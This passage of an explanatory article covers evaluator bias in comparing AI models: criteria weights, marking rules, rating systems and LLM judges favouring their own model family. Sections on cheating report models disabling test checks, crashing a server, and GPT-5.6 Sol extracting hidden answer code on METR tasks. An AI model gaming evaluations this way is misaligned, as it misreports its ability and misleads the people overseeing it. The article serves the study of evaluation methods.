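# Evaluator bias when choosing between AI models, and the practices used against it

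## What evaluator bias is, and how AI models are compared

Evaluator bias is a systematic advantage or disadvantage that an AI model gets in a comparison because of who evaluates it or how, rather than how well it suits the stated purpose. The evaluator is the person, organisation or AI model that designs, runs or grades the comparison, and the models being compared are the candidates. Many candidates are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Evaluators write the tests, mark the answers and decide how the marks determine a winner, and each step can favour one candidate over another. They try to limit bias by publishing their selection rules in advance, keeping different rankings separate, bringing in independent human reviewers, rotating the graders, and withholding a decision when they cannot rule out bias.

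### One decision from start to finish

Suppose an energy supplier wants an AI model to answer customers' questions about bills, tariffs and moving house, and has narrowed the field to candidate A and candidate B. It first sets criteria, the qualities that make a model suitable. Britain's Government Digital Service faced a similar task with GOV.UK Chat, an assistant for questions about public services, and tested OpenAI's models first and Anthropic's later. In an answer to the House of Lords, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), a minister listed the grounds for selection as performance, security, data protection, cost and alignment with government standards. The list doesn't include weights, such as how much extra cost a gain in security is worth, and whoever chooses them partly determines which model wins.

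Each criterion also needs a metric, a defined way of turning it into a number. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) warns evaluators not to confuse the two, because they can then no longer ask whether the metric suits the goal. When Intercom, which sells customer-service software, moved its bot Fin from ChatGPT to Claude, it compared the models' resolution rates across millions of answers, co-founder Des Traynor told Fortune (2024). The new version resolved 51% of queries on average, with an answer accuracy of 99.9%. Two bots that accurate would score almost the same on accuracy, though one may resolve far more queries than the other.

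The supplier next needs test items, the questions that both candidates must answer. Intercom tests models on transcripts of real support conversations, as OpenAI describes in a customer story, and the supplier can do the same with 400 questions that it chooses from its own files. If customers complain about heating bills in January and students report changes of address in September, a candidate that is good at arithmetic will look better on the January sample.

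A model usually receives a customer's question along with other information. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a system that retrieves relevant information and passes it to the model, which writes the reply. This kind of software around a model is called a harness, and it sets the model's tools, memory and answer format. If the supplier has spent a year adjusting its harness to candidate A, candidate B starts with instructions that suit candidate A.

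One remedy is to give both models identical instructions, and another is to tune the instructions for each. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to keep the scoring criteria and graders the same for every model, but to decide how to handle prompts based on what they want to learn. A prompt that works badly on one model reveals little about what that model could do. Both policies are defensible, and they can produce different winners. The supplier also chooses how much computation each model may use before answering and which company runs the model. The guide notes that the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on the provider.

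Then someone grades the answers and the supplier combines the grades. Candidate B might have the higher average grade even if two customers out of 400 receive answers saying that they may stop paying their bills. B would then rank above A by average grade but below A if the supplier ranked them by their worst answers.

Even a clear ranking doesn't settle which model to use. Intercom follows its offline tests with live A/B trials, in which different customers get different models. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports two public pilots that measured accuracy, reliability, speed, safety and user trust, and a model can easily lead on some of these and trail on others. The supplier has to decide how large a lead justifies switching, and what to do if the live trial contradicts the offline test.

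Published accounts of such choices also need careful reading, since sellers write many of them. According to OpenAI, Intercom checked instruction following, the accuracy of tool calls and overall coherence. Anthropic, writing about the same customer, lists answer accuracy, resolution rates, customer satisfaction and response quality, and reports that Claude consistently outperformed the other models. Both accounts may be accurate, but a buyer who copied either list would be using criteria that the developer of one of the candidates had selected for advertising.

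### Grading open-ended answers

A question about a confusing bill has many acceptable answers, so the evaluator needs a human or machine grader to judge them. A short program could grade the test if every question had one correct answer.

In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two unnamed models' answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In direct scoring, the grader sees one answer at a time and gives it a number, often from 1 to 10. A rubric breaks the judgement into written criteria, such as whether the answer states the correct tariff, gives the deadline for a complaint, and avoids promising a refund that the company does not owe. In the simplest case, the grader marks each criterion yes or no, and the score is the share of yes marks.

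Pairwise comparison is the easiest method for the grader, but it cannot show whether both answers are bad, and the work grows quickly: two candidates make one pair and ten make 45. Evaluators should also show each pair in both orders, because the position of an answer can change the verdict. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) compared four families of models on 194 prompts, which took 9,312 judgments with six pairs, two orders and four judges. Direct scoring takes fewer judgments, and evaluators can track the scores from month to month, but the scores depend on each grader's own idea of what a 7 means. With a rubric, its author makes some of those decisions for the grader by choosing which facts earn a mark. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested AI graders on medical answers, found that seven of eight still favoured their own answers when they had no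 rubric to follow, so rubrics alone do not explain this bias.

LLM judges, large language models used as graders, came into use mainly because human graders are slow. Users in the GOV.UK Chat pilots asked 26,000 questions. Grading two models' answers to all of them, at two minutes per answer, would take one person about 1,700 hours, most of a working year. The International Network gives scale and consistency as the advantages of automated grading, but says evaluators should check the judge's verdicts against human ones on a representative sample. It also warns that the decision to automate draws evaluators towards qualities that a machine can score easily, which may not be the ones they care about.

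### From wins to a ranking

Pairwise verdicts are only a pile of wins and losses until someone fits a model to them. The usual one, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each candidate a single number, its ability θ, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their abilities:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

A computer then finds the abilities that best fit all the results. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve on a different scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. In their original form, they change after every game. Both methods can rank two candidates that were never compared directly by using their results against shared opponents.

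The formula has no term for the grader. Suppose A and B are equally good, but a grader's taste raises A's win rate from 50% to 55%. A gains about 35 Elo points, and the ranking doesn't distinguish them from points gained by being better.

### What counts as bias, and what does not

Bias favours the same candidate each time the supplier repeats the comparison with the same grader and method, whereas random noise favours A on one occasion and B on the next. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two LLM judges scored the same answers to 29 questions over 50 trials, and 44.7% of the variance in the scores came from the judges' own inconsistency on a given question. The difference between a single 8 and a single 9 may therefore be only noise.

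A consistent judge can still be biased. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that agreement across repeated samples at one prompt measures only the randomness in the judge's output. For example, a judge that gives model A an undeserved half point every time would show perfect agreement despite its bias.

Contamination and gaming can also push a score above a candidate's real quality, but unlike evaluator bias, they originate in the candidate's training or behaviour. Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into the training data, so that the candidate recalls what it should work out. Gaming is cheating during the test. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes cases from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which models disabled the checks in a coding test, or crashed a server when the task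 was to exploit a particular weakness in it. On one internal benchmark, at least 4.8% of the logs showed a model succeeding by cheating. Fresh questions and more tightly specified tasks help against these problems, but they don't correct a biased grader.

The boundary between contamination and evaluator bias blurs once the evaluator knows about the contamination. If the supplier learns that A's developer trained on its 400 questions and still uses them, the leak is contamination and the decision to use them is evaluator bias. Even a sincere grader can be biased, because bias doesn't require intent. NIST, the American standards institute to which the Center belongs, similarly identifies cheating by whether a solution departs from what the evaluator wanted to measure, regardless of what the model understood.

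Evaluators can also differ in their values. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 critical studies and concluded that no benchmark is neutral, because each rests on decisions about what ought to count. The definition of evaluator bias measures quality against the stated purpose, so these decisions alone don't make every evaluator biased, which would make the term useless.

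A buyer who says in advance that answers should be short, because customers read on their phones, is not biased in preferring model A for its brevity, even if model B's developer dislikes the criterion. But suppose the stated criterion is accuracy, and a grader who likes brevity gives 8 to A's two-sentence reply and 7 to B's two paragraphs, which are just as accurate. The same preference is now evaluator bias, because A gained a point for something outside the evaluation's purpose.

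The example is less clear if short answers really are more accurate, which they may be because fewer sentences leave less room for error. A grader who scores them higher could then be doing the job properly. To find out whether the grader is biased, the evaluator has to compare the scores given to equally accurate answers of different lengths. A buyer who adds brevity to the criteria after noticing that model A is terse also biases the comparison towards A, even though the preference is stated openly. If an evaluator never stated a purpose, nobody can show bias or rule it out.

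### A score in four parts

A simple formula separates these influences. The score that grader *j* gives to candidate *c* on one test item is

$$X_{jc} = q_c + l_j + g_{jc} + e$$

Here *q* is the candidate's true quality for the stated purpose. The grader's leniency, *l*, is how high it scores candidates on average. The interaction, *g*, is what this grader adds or subtracts for this candidate in particular, and *e* is noise.

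Suppose model A has a true quality of 7.0 and model B has a true quality of 7.4. The grader is an LLM judge from A's model family, meaning that one developer trained both in the same lineage. The judge has a leniency of +0.8 and an interaction of +0.3 with A and −0.3 with B. Ignoring noise, A scores 7.0 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 8.1 and B scores 7.4 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 7.9, so the worse model wins by 0.2.

Leniency played no part in that, because it raised both scores by 0.8 and cancelled out in the difference. If the supplier had sent B's answers to a second, strict grader with a leniency of −0.5, A would have started 1.3 points ahead. This is why every candidate should have the same graders. Awuni and colleagues show that pairwise grading removes leniency, since each comparison has only one win to give, but the interaction remains in both formats.

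More test items do not remove it either. If the noise on a single answer has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and is independent from one answer to the next, the supplier's prospects look like this:

| Test items | Random error in the gap between A and B (standard error) | Chance that B, the better model, comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.42 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.21 | 17% |
| 2,500 | 0.04 | under 0.001% |

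With 25 questions, B has about a one in three chance of scoring higher than A by luck. With 2,500 questions, it has almost no chance, because the measured gap settles at 0.2 in A's favour, so the larger test makes the supplier more confident in the wrong model.

Real scores contain both effects. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models grade their own and one another's answers to 80 general questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Gemini 3 Flash gave its own answers 9.88 and those of GPT-5.2 9.71. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same two models 8.68 and 8.49, so it was more than a point stricter, but the gap between them was almost the same. GPT-5.2 reversed the order, giving Gemini 8.20 and itself 8.67. The other four judges all put Gemini ahead, by 0.11 to 0.19, so the reversal is an interaction.

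This is not yet proof of bias, because GPT-5.2 may detect merits in its own answers that the other graders miss. A table of this kind shows only how graders differ from one another, and Zhu and colleagues note that any bias shared by the whole panel becomes part of the estimate of quality.

A judge that is lenient towards every model can also appear to favour its own family. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, used three LLM judges to score 25 models. One judge, Llama 4 Maverick, at first appeared to overrate itself, but it overrated all the models. After the evaluators subtracted this general leniency, its remaining bias towards its own family was slightly negative, and its own scores placed it last of the 25.

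The formula treats leniency as a constant, a simplification that matters in practice. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared LLM judges with human markers on school essays, including some from Brazil's national exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human mark and the strongest fifth 216 points below it, though the study treats these figures as upper bounds. A grader like this narrows the gap between good and bad candidates, which can change a decision even when their order stays the same. Suppose B leads A on quality by 0.4 points, and the supplier counts B's higher price as a penalty of 0.3. The supplier should buy B, but will buy A if the grader halves the quality gap to 0.2.

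## How the choice of criteria decides which model wins

An evaluator can change the winner without changing the models, the questions or the graders. Suppose the energy supplier's candidate A scores 90 for accuracy and 60 for cost, while candidate B scores 80 and 85, and a higher score is better on both. If accuracy has weight *w* and cost has the rest, the totals are

$$A = 90w + 60(1-w), \qquad B = 80w + 85(1-w)$$

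Suppose model A scores 10 points better than model B on accuracy and 25 points worse on cost. If accuracy has weight *w* and cost has weight 1 − *w*, A wins only if 10*w* is greater than 25(1 − *w*), which means accuracy must have more than about 71% of the weight.

| Weight on accuracy | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.0 | 82.5 | B |
| 70% | 81.0 | 81.5 | B |
| 75% | 82.5 | 81.25 | A |
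| 90% | 87.0 | 80.5 | A |

A company that gets complaints when its answers are wrong could reasonably give accuracy a weight of either 70% or 75%. If the two weights favor different models, someone who chooses the weight after seeing the scores is in effect choosing which model wins.

The scale of each score also acts as a weight, and it is easier to overlook. Suppose the cost score is 100 minus the percentage of a £40,000 monthly budget that the model would use. A costs £16,000 a month and B costs £6,000, so their scores are 60 and 85. If the supplier had set the budget at £80,000, the same bills would give scores of 80 and 92.5, and A would need only 56% of the weight on accuracy to win. With 60% of the weight on accuracy, changing the budget therefore changes the winner from B to A.

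Changing the weights given to different criteria can't change the ranking if one model is better on all of them, but leading models often involve a trade-off. OpenAI says that its GPT-5.6 Sol comes within one point of Anthropic's Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of several abilities, at roughly half the estimated cost and in 61% less time. A buyer who ranks by the index alone would choose Fable 5, but one who gives cost even a modest weight would probably choose Sol. OpenAI therefore has a reason to advertise comparisons that include cost.

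### Correct answers marked wrong

Marking rules can have the same effect as weights. The AI platform Hugging Face ran a public ranking of open models called the Open LLM Leaderboard, which included MATH-Hard, a test of 1,324 difficult problems. Models had to end each answer with a set sentence, and a program then extracted the answer and compared it with the correct one. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) explains that the program rejected many correct answers because of their format. Some models introduced the answer with different wording. In other cases the program extracted the answer but treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different, although they were equal to the precision given.

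Hugging Face replaced the marking program and re-marked all 3,751 models ever submitted. On average, each was credited with 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. Scores for the Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because they usually put the answer in a mathematical box that the old program couldn't read. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the maths ranking. The first four places on the overall leaderboard, which combined maths with other tests, stayed the same, but some models lower down rose by 200 places or more.

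In July 2024, a user called invalid-access asked in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score on HF Open LLM* why Meta's large model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored only 2.72, and someone replied that a parsing error might be the cause. Hugging Face published the correction seven months later, in February 2025, and has since archived the leaderboard.

If the purpose was to measure mathematical ability, the old grading program was biased, because it marked some model families down for their punctuation. A company that feeds a model's answers straight into other software might defend the strict rule, because it can't use an answer in the wrong format. But it would have to say that it was testing whether models follow a format, whereas the leaderboard presented the score as a measure of mathematical ability.

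### Freezing the predictions and changing the rules

Other disputes over marking have no such obvious culprit. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, use the term "evaluation contract" for the rules under which a score is produced: the scoring formula, the version of the reference answers, the decision threshold, the output format and the language of the prompt. They froze the predictions of several systems and changed one of the first three rules at a time, so any change in the order had to come from the rules. (A new format or prompt language needs new predictions.)

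Most of this work concerns relation extraction, in which a system lists the connections between things mentioned in a document, such as a person and their employer. Researchers often report how much better a system does on connections within one sentence than on those that span several, and treat a small gap as a sign of ability. Lu and colleagues compared this gap for two methods, ATLOP and P3M, on 498 documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, ATLOP's gap was 0.0309 larger than P3M's with the original reference answers, but 0.0053 smaller with a revised set.

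The total change was 0.0363 after rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0204 to 0.0529, so the switch almost certainly affected the comparison. The new order is much less certain, because the interval for the second difference, from −0.0190 to +0.0086, includes zero. The safest reading is that a clear difference became a tie.

The revision mattered because the original annotators had missed many true relations, and systems lost marks for finding them. The revision added 10,887 relations to the 498 documents. About 71% of these crossed sentence boundaries, and the systems had found different numbers of them.

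Across 57 such checks, covering 21 pairs of systems, the order reversed thirteen times. Ten reversals came from the threshold, three from the reference answers and none from the scoring formula. The ten aren't independent, because they all compare the same two rules. Under one, every system reports a relation when its confidence score passes 0.5, and under the other, each system uses its own cut-off. The common cut-off lowered the ATLOP systems' F1 by between 47 and 61 points. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of reported relations that are right with the share of true relations the system found. The ATLOP systems' confidence scores are not probabilities, so 0.5 has no special meaning for them, and a common cut-off can favour one system over another even though it sounds fairer.

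Lu and colleagues prove that a change of rules cannot reverse a lead larger than the combined changes in the two models' scores. If B leads A by 4 points, and the new rules move A's score by at most 1 point and B's by at most 2, B must still lead by at least 1. Outside relation extraction, reversals were rarer. Among the 120 possible pairs of 16 translation systems, replacing one common scoring formula with another reversed 3 pairs, and replacing the first formula with one that uses a language model to compare meanings reversed 10. Stricter tests lowered the scores of three coding models, but the best one still ranked first.

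The evidence for the 0.0363 reversal has some weaknesses. Lu and colleagues label all the reversals exploratory, meaning they were not testing a prediction fixed in advance. They also had to retrain the systems, because the published versions they reran scored 3.6 to 10 points below the published results. Their registration is also weaker than a standard one. They fixed the plan on 3 October 2026 and logged 147 amendments, but they recorded the dates themselves, and part of the main confirmatory data already existed when they fixed the plan.

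ATLOP beat DREEAM when their existing predictions were scored against the revised answers, reversing the published ranking. But when Lu and colleagues retrained both methods on revised training data, DREEAM led again by 0.48 points. Rescoring old predictions can therefore show that a ranking depends on the answer key, but not which method would be better for someone who trains it on revised data.

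### Declaring a tie when the rules disagree

Lu and colleagues propose that evaluators list the acceptable rules, put the scores from each on a common scale and average them, instead of picking one rule. Evaluators would then recalculate the difference between two systems on many random resamples of the test items. If the resulting confidence interval includes zero, they would treat the two systems as tied.

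On two sets of translation results from 2019, the method declared ties for all 14 pairs whose order depended on the scoring formula. However, 66.1% of its declared ties for German to English and 88.0% for Chinese to English were false ties, meaning that at least one rule on its own clearly separated the pair. These are not necessarily mistakes, because the single rule that separates a pair may itself be wrong. Using only one rule produced similar rates of false ties, between 58.7% and 71% for German and between 86% and 91% for Chinese.

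The method also does worst where buyers would most need it. It covered 73% of 180 reversals in newer translation data, but only 3 of 13 in relation extraction. Lu and colleagues suggest using it where fewer than about one pair in ten changes order and choosing between the rules on their merits elsewhere, but they base that limit on only three datasets.

A tie would be useful to the supplier, even though it still has to buy a model. If A and B tie on quality under all the acceptable rules, the supplier can buy the cheaper one and say that price decided it, instead of presenting a preference for B as a finding about accuracy.

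### When the model cheats

When a model games a test, the evaluator decides what to do with the results. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, faced this decision with GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

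| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* compares these figures with the result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was at least 16 hours. Sol is behind Mythos under the first rule and far ahead under the third. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places the 11.3-hour result roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model.

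A company that wants software written within its rules should prefer the first figure, because it cannot use work done by breaking them. Someone studying security might want to know what Sol can achieve when it ignores instructions, but the third figure is a poor measure even of that, because real software projects seldom have an answer key to steal. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

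METR considers none of the three figures robust. Only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so all comparisons at this length are fragile, and the interval around the 11.3-hour figure includes 16 hours. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. METR already had a standard counting rule, so nobody can reasonably accuse it of choosing 11.3 hours after seeing the alternatives. But METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the evaluator can influence the result even when the counting rule is fixed.

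### The settings of a rating system

Leaderboards built on pairwise votes add another choice, the method that turns the votes into ratings. Elo updates a model's rating after each comparison:

$$\text{new rating} = \text{old rating} + k \times (\text{result} - \text{expected result})$$

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *k* is a setting that determines how far one comparison can move the rating. Suppose models A and B both start at 1,000 points, *k* is 32, A wins the first comparison and B wins the second. After the first, A rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. B's win then counts for slightly more because it beat a higher-rated opponent, so B finishes at about 1,001.5 and A at 998.5. B leads only because it won last. With *k* at 4, the gap would be under a tenth of a point.

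Giving recent games more weight makes sense in chess because players improve and decline over their careers. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* points out that AI models don't change between releases, so the order of their comparisons should not matter. When Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) averaged Elo ratings over 1,000 random orders in *Ranking Unraveled*, some models' ranks still depended on whether *k* was 3 or 5.

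Daynauth and colleagues also compared Elo with Bradley–Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain method on 244,978 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. Glicko resembles Elo but tracks how uncertain each rating is, and the Markov chain method simulates walkers who tend to move from losing models to winning ones. They checked how often each ranking preserved the order when one model had beaten a second and the second had beaten a third, and how well it predicted votes they had held back.

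| Method | Three-way orders preserved | Accuracy of predictions (F1, from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77% | 0.82 |
| Elo | 68% | 0.90 |
| Glicko | 57% | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 0.77 |

Bradley–Terry is best by one measure and Elo by the other. For data like Arena's, Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko over both. It predicts almost as well as Elo and depends less on its settings. Choosing a ranking method involves the same kind of trade-off as choosing between A and B. Lingjia Tang, one of the study's leaders, told Michigan Engineering that there was "no single right answer."

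The choice of ranking method matters less when every model takes part in a similar number of comparisons. In the Arena data, some models had only 954 comparisons and others had 30,416, and Bradley–Terry can overrate a new model that wins a few early votes. In a second dataset, where each of 11 models had between 501 and 529 comparisons, the four methods predicted about equally well and their rankings were much closer. The supplier controls its own test, so it can compare A and B on all 400 questions.

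### Favouring a model without meaning to

Someone who wants A to win can try different weights until it does. A sincere evaluator can also adjust the weights in A's favour without meaning to. For example, the supplier's project manager, who has worked with A for a year, might see B win when accuracy has a weight of 70%. The result looks odd to her, so she checks the weights, remembers how many complaints came from wrong answers, and raises the weight on accuracy to 75%. Each step is defensible, but she would not have checked the weights if A had won.

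Trying several criteria makes a favourable result likely by luck alone. If A and B are equally good, and five unrelated criteria each have an even chance of putting A ahead, at least one will do so 97% of the time. Statistical tests reduce the problem without removing it. If the evaluator accepts only a lead for A that chance would produce 2.5% of the time, ten unrelated criteria still give a 22% chance of finding at least one. Real criteria overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but a reader who sees only the criterion the evaluator kept cannot correct for the others.

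Even honest corrections can introduce bias if evaluators look for errors only in results that surprise them. Hugging Face found the MATH-Hard error when it investigated why the Qwen models' scores were suspiciously lower than those their developer had reported. A bug that raised their scores would probably have attracted less attention. Correcting only Qwen's answers would have replaced one bias with another, but Hugging Face avoided most of this problem by re-marking every model with the new program.

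TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* describes a dispute over Chatbot Arena. Critics say that private testing of unreleased models and selective disclosure can distort the public ranking, and Arena disputes several of their conclusions. Readers can ask for the results under every criterion the evaluator tried without knowing anyone's intentions. The supplier could report that A wins when accuracy has more than 71% of the weight and B wins below that, and its directors could then argue about how much weight accuracy should have.

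### If no criterion is neutral

One might object that choosing any weight, threshold or rule about cheating requires a view about what matters, so calling the choice biased would be meaningless.

But the charge rests on the stated purpose rather than on neutrality. The old MATH-Hard program did not measure what its leaderboard claimed to measure, and the project manager chose the criterion based on the result. A person who cares only about accuracy could make both complaints against someone else who cares only about accuracy. TAIRC cites similar NIST guidance that suitable metrics depend on the purpose and audience, and that evaluators should record why they chose theirs and which risks they did not measure.

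The model's purpose can also determine the weights more fully than the objection suggests. Suppose the supplier gets 100,000 questions a month, and an accuracy score of 90 means that 90% of the answers are right. A would then give 10,000 fewer wrong answers than B and cost £10,000 more, so it is worth buying if a wrong answer costs the supplier more than £1. If a typical wrong answer leads to a phone call that costs £4, the supplier should choose A. The call centre can supply the £4 figure without knowing which models are being considered, and changing the nominal budget no longer affects the result.

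Some harms have no agreed price, such as the distress of a customer who stops paying because of bad advice and then gets a visit from a debt collector. The supplier has to make a value judgement about these harms, and people with different values may reasonably choose different models. Setting the weights early doesn't guarantee that they are fair either. A manager who already knows that A is accurate and expensive can set a weight of 75% before the test begins. The only way to challenge her is to ask whether the supplier would give the same reasons for that weight if B were the accurate one.

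## How AI graders favour their own outputs and their own family

Suppose the energy supplier has an LLM judge grade its 400 test answers, and the judge comes from the developer of candidate A. If the judge and A are the same model, the judge may show self-preference, which means favouring its own outputs more than their quality warrants. If A is a smaller or older model from the judge's family, the judge may show family preference, which is the same bias towards the outputs of other models in its family.

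A judge and a candidate may not be independent even if they come from different companies. Preference leakage occurs when a judge favours models trained on data that the judge generated. If the supplier trained candidate B further on 5,000 replies written by the judge, for example, B would pick up the judge's style and could gain marks for it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, cite experiments by Dawei Li and colleagues that found this effect. They add that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers use similar training data or train one model to imitate another, and that how to measure such a relationship is still an open question.

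### Telling favouritism from quality

A judge may score models from its own family higher because they are better. If it prefers model A from its family in 60% of comparisons, it may be biased, or A may have given the better answer in 60% of them. Scoring A higher than people do doesn't prove favouritism either, because the judge may be lenient with every model.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with both problems in one regression. Leaving out some minor terms, it describes the score that judge *j* gives to an answer as

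$$\text{score} = \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j \,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_j \,[\text{relative's answer}] + \text{noise}$$

Here *S* is the human score for the same answer, δ is the judge's leniency, and β is how closely the judge follows the human scores. Each bracket equals 1 if the description is true and 0 if it isn't, so γ measures self-preference and λ measures family preference. Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and δ is 0. If people score two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to an unrelated model's.

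Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained people scored every answer on qualities such as helpfulness and faithfulness to a source text. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, mainly on faithfulness. The effects were small, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so a 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be no larger than the self-preference effect.

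The method uses human scores as the reference standard and assumes that people and AI judges share any other bias, such as a preference for long answers. If only the judge favours long answers and its own happen to be long, the regression will count this length bias as self-preference.

### Comparing several judges on the same candidate

Awuni and colleagues compared judges with one another, so they didn't need a human score for every answer. Their 9,312 judgments covered four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), with one judge from each. No judge graded its own answers, so the experiment measures family preference rather than self-preference.

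Each comparison has one point to give. A candidate gets the whole point if it wins in both orders, and half a point if the winner changes with the order. *P*(*j*, *c*) is the average share that judge *j* gives to family *c*, and it has three parts:

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + g_{jc}$$

The term *b* is how far the family scores above or below average across all the judges, and *g* is the interaction between this judge and this family. There is no term for leniency because pairwise grading removes it.

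The obvious way to look for bias is to take one judge and compare its support for its own family with its support for the other three. This is the row-wise statistic, named after the judge's row in the table of results:

$$\text{Row-wise}_f = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c) = \frac{4}{3}\,(b_f + g_{ff})$$

The row-wise statistic still includes *b*. Qwen's judge gave Qwen 62.0% of the points and the other families 46.0% on average, a gap of 16 percentage points. Yi's judge gave Yi 49.7% and the others 50.1%. Qwen was the strongest family and Yi the weakest, which could explain why Qwen's judge looks heavily biased and Yi's looks fair. Across the four families, the statistic had a correlation of 0.95 with their Bradley–Terry abilities, so it mostly measured how good each family was.

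The column-wise statistic keeps the candidate the same and changes the judge:

$$\text{Column-wise}_f = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \frac{4}{3}\,g_{ff}$$

Both terms now contain the same *b*, which cancels. The other three judges gave Qwen 54.4% and Yi 42.1%, so each family got 7.6 points more from its own judge.

| Family | Share from its own judge | Average share from the other three | Row-wise gap | Column-wise lift |
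|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | about 6 points | 3.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16 points | 7.6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | about 6 points | 8.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 points | 7.6 points |

On average, a judge gives its own family's answers 6.7 percentage points more than the other three judges do, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. A buyer who replaced a related judge with a neutral one would see a slightly smaller difference, because the other three judges aren't all neutral. When Qwen faces Yi, for instance, one of them is Yi's own judge. Multiplying the average by three quarters gives the interaction between judge and family, about 5 percentage points. If model A's answers deserve 46% of the points against model B's, a judge from A's family would give them about 51%, and A would win.

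Awuni and colleagues also checked whether the judges favoured their own family only because its answers were better. Two researchers trained in language technology compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They agreed on 266 pairs, of which the analysis could use 248. On that subset, the same-family effect was 0.370 on a log-odds scale, or about 45% higher odds of support. If better answers explained the effect, it should have shrunk when the analysis took the human verdicts into account, but it was 0.382. However, the researchers disagreed on a third of the pairs, so they could have missed smaller differences in quality.

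A second run, with smaller judges at full numerical precision, gave almost the same average lift, 6.6 points. All four families again had positive lifts, but only Gemma's and Yi's were statistically clear on their own. The average also depends on which judges are on the panel, and it falls to 3.7 points without Qwen's.

These are open-weight models from 2024, which anyone can download. They were not especially good judges, as the panel matched the agreed human verdict 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common verdict. The direction of the effect is probably more useful to a buyer than its size of 6.7 points, which may not hold for a current model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

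### Familiar text

AI judges may favour answers from their own model family because the text is familiar. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word). In the same experiment, judges gave tokens a typical probability of about 50% in answers from their own family and 25% in answers from unrelated models. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the same-family effect fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

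That doesn't mean familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because coefficients in this kind of model can change for technical reasons when a new variable is added. A related model's answers might also be predictable because they avoid odd mistakes, which would be a good reason to prefer them. Awuni and colleagues suggest varying how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same, which would be a much better test.

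Pombal and colleagues found, by contrast, that self-preference correlated with a judge's ability to recognise its own outputs and with their length, but less with their predictability. The two findings can both be right, since a judge can't recognise an answer from another model in its family as its own. If familiarity is a cause, it would also help explain preference leakage, because a model trained on the judge's text would write in a way the judge finds predictable.

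### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues tested whether self-preference persists when the criteria leave no room for taste, using rubrics that a program can mark. They used IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", and 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with 5,685 separate tests. Twelve models wrote answers and then judged them, and the program determined which answers had passed.

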